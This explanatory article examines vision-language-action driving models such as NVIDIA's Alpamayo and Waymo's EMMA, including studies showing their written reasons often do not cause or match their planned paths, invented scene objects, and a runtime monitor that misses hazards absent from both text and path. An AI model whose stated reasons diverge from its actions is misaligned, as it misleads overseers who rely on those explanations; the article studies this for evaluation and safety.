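A robotaxi would need less help from remote staff if it could interpret unusual scenes itself. A police officer may wave traffic through a red light, a fire hose may lie across the lane, or a truck may carry a stop sign that doesn't apply to traffic. Even if a detector labels the officer, the light and the sign correctly, the car may still act wrongly, because the right action depends on how the objects in the scene relate to each other. Large models trained on images and text might do better, since they have learned from descriptions of police officers and fire hoses as well as from driving.

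The chip maker NVIDIA claims that such models bring "human-like thinking" to driving decisions. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi make similar claims for their systems, according to Axios. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, a set of slides by Vanhoucke, gives a more modest example from Waymo's research. Someone asks a model whether they can park in a particular spot at 4 p.m. on a Wednesday, and the model's answer is yes, for up to an hour. A correct answer requires combining the parking rules with the day and time.

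### From camera images to a path

A vision-language-action model produces a path for the car as well as text. NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1, which the company describes in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), works in five steps:

1. An image network turns each camera picture into tokens, by default 160 per picture.
2. A language model takes in these tokens, along with the car's recent motion and any route instructions.
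3. The language model writes a reason for what the car should do, one token at a time. It might write that the car should move right because barriers block the left side of the lane.
4. A separate network, the action expert, generates 64 pairs of numbers, one for each tenth of a second. Each pair gives an acceleration and a curvature, or how sharply the car turns.
5. Equations of motion convert these pairs into the car's positions over the next 6.4 seconds.

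The action expert starts from random numbers and gradually turns them into a plan. In training, it receives a mixture of random noise, ε, and the human driver's real action, a:

zₜ = (1 − t)ε + ta

The action expert learns to predict a − ε, the direction from the noise ε to the action a. For example, if the noise for one acceleration is 1 and the driver's value is −2, the direction is −3. On the road there is no recorded action, so the action expert starts from noise and takes five steps, each adding 0.2 times the direction it predicts. If it predicts perfectly in this example, each step adds −0.6, and the fifth reaches −2. Different starting noise can lead to a different path, so the model can propose several.

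According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), the action expert uses both the written reason and the language model's internal record of the images, the prompt and the car's motion. The car could therefore brake for a pedestrian the text doesn't mention, or fail to brake for one it does mention.

Writing out a reason also takes time. On a workstation graphics card, NVIDIA's system needed 29 milliseconds to produce a path without a reason and 99 milliseconds with a 40-token reason. A car moving at 15 metres per second travels about a metre in the extra 70 milliseconds. At the same rate of writing, a 400-token reason would add enough time for the car to travel more than 10 metres.

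This delay is the main reason for pairing a fast driving network with a slower reasoning one, as Waymo's cars do. Waymo (2026) compares the arrangement to "thinking fast and slow". Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, told Understanding AI that milliseconds matter when something appears from behind a parked car. The car usually has more time to respond to a closed road. The fast network still has to check whether the slower network's answer is out of date, because a pedestrian may have stepped into the lane while the slower network was working.

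### NVIDIA's results for Alpamayo

NVIDIA compared Alpamayo-R1 with a version trained to produce only a path. The error was the average distance, over six seconds, between the path the car drove and the closest of six predicted paths. When the models also received the route, writing a reason reduced this error from 0.834 to 0.794 metres on held-out recordings, and from 0.994 to 0.868 metres on difficult ones. Scoring only the closest path favours the models, because a real car has to follow one path, chosen before it's clear which is best.

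The closed-loop test covered 75 difficult scenes of 20 seconds each. The share of scenes in which the car left the road fell from 17% (±3 percentage points) to 11% (±2), and the share with a close encounter fell from 4% to 3%. In its summary, NVIDIA calls the second change a 25% reduction, but one percentage point of 75 scenes is less than one scene. Other road users followed their recorded paths whatever the car did, so the test couldn't show how they would have reacted. NVIDIA also drove a car with the model on city streets and reported no human intervention, but didn't say how far it drove.

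These results are some evidence that training with reasons helps in difficult scenes, but they don't show that the car uses the reasons as a person would. Learning to write reasons may have taught the network which objects matter, and that could improve the path even if the text had no effect during driving.

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1.5 10B* (2026) describes a successor released in March. NVIDIA trained this model further with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many outputs and learns from a score for each. Alpamayo 2 Super followed in the summer, with a view all around the car and 34 billion parameters instead of about 10 billion. The table gives NVIDIA's own figures.

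| Test | Alpamayo 1.5 | Alpamayo 2 Super |
|---|---|---|
| Path error, closest of six (1,434 difficult samples) | 0.916 m | 0.911 m |
| Closed-loop score (913 scenes) | 1.37 ± 0.10 | 1.50 ± 0.13 |
| LingoQA, questions about driving scenes | 74.2 | 79.2 |
| NVIDIA's benchmark of written reasoning | 0.414 | 0.433 |

The larger model answers questions noticeably better, but its path error is only 5 millimetres smaller. Its gain in the closed-loop score is within the combined margin of error, if the margins are standard errors. In NVIDIA's earlier tests, this score was the kilometres driven between close encounters or departures from the road.

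For now, much of NVIDIA's proposed use for the larger model is outside the car. *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* suggests using it to label recordings, evaluate smaller models and train them to imitate it. Delay hardly matters for this work, but its errors can spread to every model trained on its output. When Alpamayo 2 Super labels a recording, by default it already has the path the car went on to drive, so the reason it writes for an action may be plausible without being what made the driver act.

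### Waymo's model and its rare scenes

Waymo has published more about the structure of its system than about how much the vision-language model contributes. A 2026 Waymo diagram shows the model producing written rationales. Waymo's cars had driven more than 170 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025, but that record reflects the whole system. To isolate the model's effect, Waymo would have to run the same simulated scenes with and without it.

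Waymo's research model EMMA is easier to compare with Alpamayo. It builds on Google's Gemini and takes in camera images, a route command such as "turn left" and the car's past motion, then outputs the car's future positions. It isn't the model in Waymo's robotaxis.

Waymo has also released WOD-E2E, a dataset for testing end-to-end driving in rare scenes. Its score draws on feedback from human raters, according to vionwinnie's survey notes, *Motion Planning & End-to-End VLM-Based Driving*. Such a score can be fairer than one based on distance from a single recorded path. If the recorded driver passed a fallen branch on the left, a model that passed it safely on the right would have a large path error, although a person might approve of both.

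NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* notes that Poutine, a model that combines written reasoning with reinforcement learning, won Waymo's 2025 challenge for camera-based end-to-end driving. The result is better evidence than a company's test of its own model, because the entrants competed on the same task. But the models differed in size, data and training, so the win doesn't show how much the reasoning helped.

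### Invented causes, distance and confidence

NVIDIA acknowledges that a model trained only to imitate examples may cite causes that aren't in the scene. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) measured how often descriptions matched the scene. One of the researchers works at both NVIDIA and Stanford. Gemini judged that the descriptions from a planner trained by imitation were consistent with the camera view in only 48% of German test drives. On this question, Gemini agreed with the majority of human annotators in 78 of 90 cases, so its figure is probably roughly right. A description could also fail by getting a real object wrong, so not every failure was an invented object.

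In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) asked three models for their reasons, found the object each reason depended on and erased it from the pictures, along with its shadow and reflections. The models never treated the erased object as present in their new reasons. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how often a model invents an object in an unaltered picture.

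A model can also name an object correctly but misjudge how far away it is. Alpamayo 2 Super can draw a box around an object, and its boxes overlapped the correct ones by 71% on NVIDIA's internal test. Suppose a box has the right width but only 71% of the right height. An estimate based on height alone would place a person 25 metres away at 35 metres. A car that needs 28 metres to stop would then seem to have enough room when it didn't. Alpamayo doesn't calculate distance this way, but the example shows that a good box isn't enough to judge distance safely.

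The separate action expert helps with geometry, because paths that a language model outputs as tokens tend to be less precise and less comfortable. In NVIDIA's comparison, 97% of the action expert's paths had comfortable acceleration, compared with 44% of the language model's. The action expert also drove about twice as far between incidents in simulation. It can't correct a distance that is unclear in the images, and Alpamayo has no lidar to measure it.

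Confidence is even harder to judge from text. Wang and colleagues, who built the CRUISE fusion system, cite studies that found overconfidence in vision-language models. Alpamayo's reasons, such as that the car should stop for a pedestrian, usually include no hedge or probability. Developers could have the model add "probably", or generate six reasons and count how many mention the pedestrian. Either signal would need calibrating like any other confidence estimate, and none of the results above test this.

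### Changing the reasons to see if the path changes

Manalu and colleagues at KAIST, a Korean university, tested directly whether written reasons affect driving. They had each of four models write its reason, edited the text, and had the model generate a new path from the edited text and the same images. They then measured the average distance between the new path and the original over all points.

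Any change of wording can shift a path slightly, so they subtracted the shift caused by a harmless paraphrase. They also blanked the cameras to see how much the path moved without a view of the scene. The first four columns of figures in the table show the movement beyond that caused by the paraphrase, in metres. ORION was tested on one collection of scenes and the other three models on another.

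| Model | Reason deleted | Replaced with dots | Decision rewritten | Another scene's decision | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 2.58 |
| ORION | 0.18 | 0.19 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA and ORION responded more when the text was removed than when its meaning was changed. They apparently depend on having some text in that position, but its content has little influence. Alpamayo-1.5, by contrast, seems able to drive without its reasons, though wrong ones can still misdirect it. Deleting its reason moved the path no more than a paraphrase did, while a wrong reason moved it by 0.64 metres.

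Manalu and colleagues call the link weak because no change of meaning moved a path more than 19.46% as far as blanking the cameras did. That is a very high standard, since a car with no view may plan something completely different. In the same test, the end of Alpamayo-1.5's path moved by 2.1 metres, but the measure doesn't separate movement to the side from movement along the road. A sideways shift of that size would be more than half a lane, while a shift along the road might hardly matter after six seconds of driving.

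It is also unclear how much the path should change when the text is edited. One edit replaced a decision to stop for a pedestrian with the claim that the road was clear. A car that still stopped would be acting safely, because the cameras still showed the pedestrian. But if the edited text doesn't change the path, the text can't fully explain the car's driving. Misleading signs make this conflict worse, because they could corrupt the stated reason and then the path. A cleaner test would use scenes with two safe choices, such as passing a stopped truck on either side of a wide road, and edit only the choice.

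#### Agreement without influence

Manalu and colleagues also compared each unedited reason with the path that came with it. When AutoVLA's reason gave a direction, the path ended on that side in 187 of 202 cases. The same was true in 71 of 155 cases for Alpamayo-1.5 and 59 of 121 for Alpamayo-R1, about the rate expected by chance.

The test is probably too harsh on Alpamayo, because it uses only the end of the path and many of Alpamayo's reasons concern small moves around an obstacle. A car at 15 metres per second covers 96 metres in 6.4 seconds. If the road curves right with a radius of a kilometre, the car ends up about 4.6 metres to the right of where it was first heading, even if it moved a metre left around a truck on the way.

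AutoVLA's stated reasons usually agreed with its planned path, but changing the reasons had little effect on the path. Both may follow from the images and driving instruction the model receives. Someone who checked only for agreement would conclude that AutoVLA explains its driving well, but correcting a mistake in its reasons would barely change what the car did.

### Training words and path to agree

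NVIDIA uses reinforcement learning to reduce mismatches between the decision a model states in text and the path it plans. During training, software converts the path into simple actions, such as slowing down or turning left, and compares them with the stated decision. The reward is 1 if they match in both speed and direction, and 0 otherwise.

When NVIDIA rewarded only good reasoning, the reasoning grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but agreement between the reasoning and the model's path fell from 0.62 to 0.53. This showed the need to reward agreement as well. Adding that reward raised agreement to 0.85 and reduced the path error from 2.12 to 1.92 metres. The close encounter rate fell from 6.9% to 6.2%, and a further reward for safety reduced it to 3.7%.

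The 0.85 comes from the same kind of check that supplied the reward, so an outside test is more informative. Alpamayo-1.5 has had reinforcement learning, which Manalu and colleagues say the released Alpamayo-R1 lacks. Alpamayo-1.5 responded more consistently to changes of meaning, but reinforcement learning may not be the only reason, because NVIDIA also gave Alpamayo-1.5 a newer language model.

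Foutter and colleagues extended the reward to the whole chain of reasoning. Their planner describes the scene, justifies a decision, names the action and then gives a path. A second model, Pinocchio, checks five links in this chain, including whether the description fits the images and whether the path fits the justification. The table shows the planner's results on about 20,000 recordings from Germany, after training in the United States.

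| Training reward | Path error | Description fits scene | All five links consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, imitation only | 6.12 m | 48% | 28% |
| Accurate path | 4.17 m | 52% | 43% |
| Reasoning close to an expert's | 4.28 m | 77% | 58% |
| Pinocchio | 4.32 m | 69% | 61% |

Rewarding only path accuracy improved the path by almost a third but left nearly half the descriptions inconsistent with the scene. Pinocchio gave the most consistent chains, but its path error was about 4% higher than the lowest. It was trained on Gemini's judgements, and Gemini also graded the final results, so Pinocchio and the grader may share some mistakes.

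Foutter and colleagues point out that even perfect consistency between the stated reasons and the path would not prove that the reasons cause the path. To ensure that they do, the images would have to affect the path only through the text. Such a design would be easy to inspect, but it would bring back the problem with labels, because "move left for the cyclist" doesn't specify by how many centimetres. The action expert can get that detail by reading the images directly, but then there is no guarantee that the reasons cause the path.

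A car can also check whether its stated reason agrees with its planned path while it is driving. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) develops a monitor for this and explains that the comparison is difficult because a reason usually refers to things in the scene, such as passing to the left of a cone, while the path is a list of coordinates. The monitor therefore has to work out where the cone is first. It could catch a car that writes "yield" and speeds up, but it would not detect a pedestrian missing from both the text and the path, because the two would still agree.

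### What a question-and-answer score measures

Question-and-answer benchmarks test whether a model can identify and explain what matters in a scene. CODA-LM uses CODA's pictures of unusual road objects. The model being tested describes the scene and a marked object, and suggests how to drive. A language model then grades its answers. Low scores are informative because a model that can't recognise a fire hose when asked about it probably won't work out what to do about one.

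High scores are less informative, partly because the question tells the model which object to look at, help that a car on the road doesn't get. Grading text also tends to hide errors of distance and timing. "Slow down for the pedestrian" could earn full marks whether the pedestrian is 60 metres away or 20, but at 15 metres per second a car braking firmly can stop in time only if the pedestrian is 60 metres away.

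General-purpose models can do well on such tests without being able to drive. GPT-5.5 scored 0.502 on NVIDIA's reasoning benchmark, ahead of Alpamayo 2 Super's 0.433, but NVIDIA's table gives no path error or closed-loop score for GPT-5.5. Scores for recorded paths have the opposite weakness, because a model can evidently predict many ordinary paths without visual input. Manalu and colleagues cite a study by Song and others in which planning could stay accurate without any camera images but got worse without the text inputs.

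Foutter and colleagues ran a more useful test, grading each model's words and path in the same unusual scene. They used Gemini to add a hazard, such as a fire, a falling cyclist or a vehicle driving the wrong way, to 66 recorded scenes, and then to judge whether each model's reason and path were appropriate responses and consistent with each other.

| Model | Reason responded | Path responded | Both, and consistent |
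|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 16.9% | 15.4% | 4.6% |
| Planner trained for path accuracy | 16.7% | 24.2% | 4.5% |
| Planner trained with Pinocchio | 18.2% | 31.8% | 7.6% |

Alpamayo-1.5 got both the reason and the path right 4.6% of the time, little better than the 2.6% or so expected by coincidence if the two were unrelated. Pinocchio's 7.6% amounts to only about five scenes against three, which Foutter and colleagues describe as a 1.6-fold improvement. The gain in paths is more convincing. Pinocchio's path was right in 21 scenes, compared with 16 for the planner trained only for path accuracy and about 10 for Alpamayo-1.5. None of the models had trained on AI-generated pictures, which may have lowered all the scores. The test was also open-loop, so it can't show whether a car that missed the cyclist at first would have braked a moment later.
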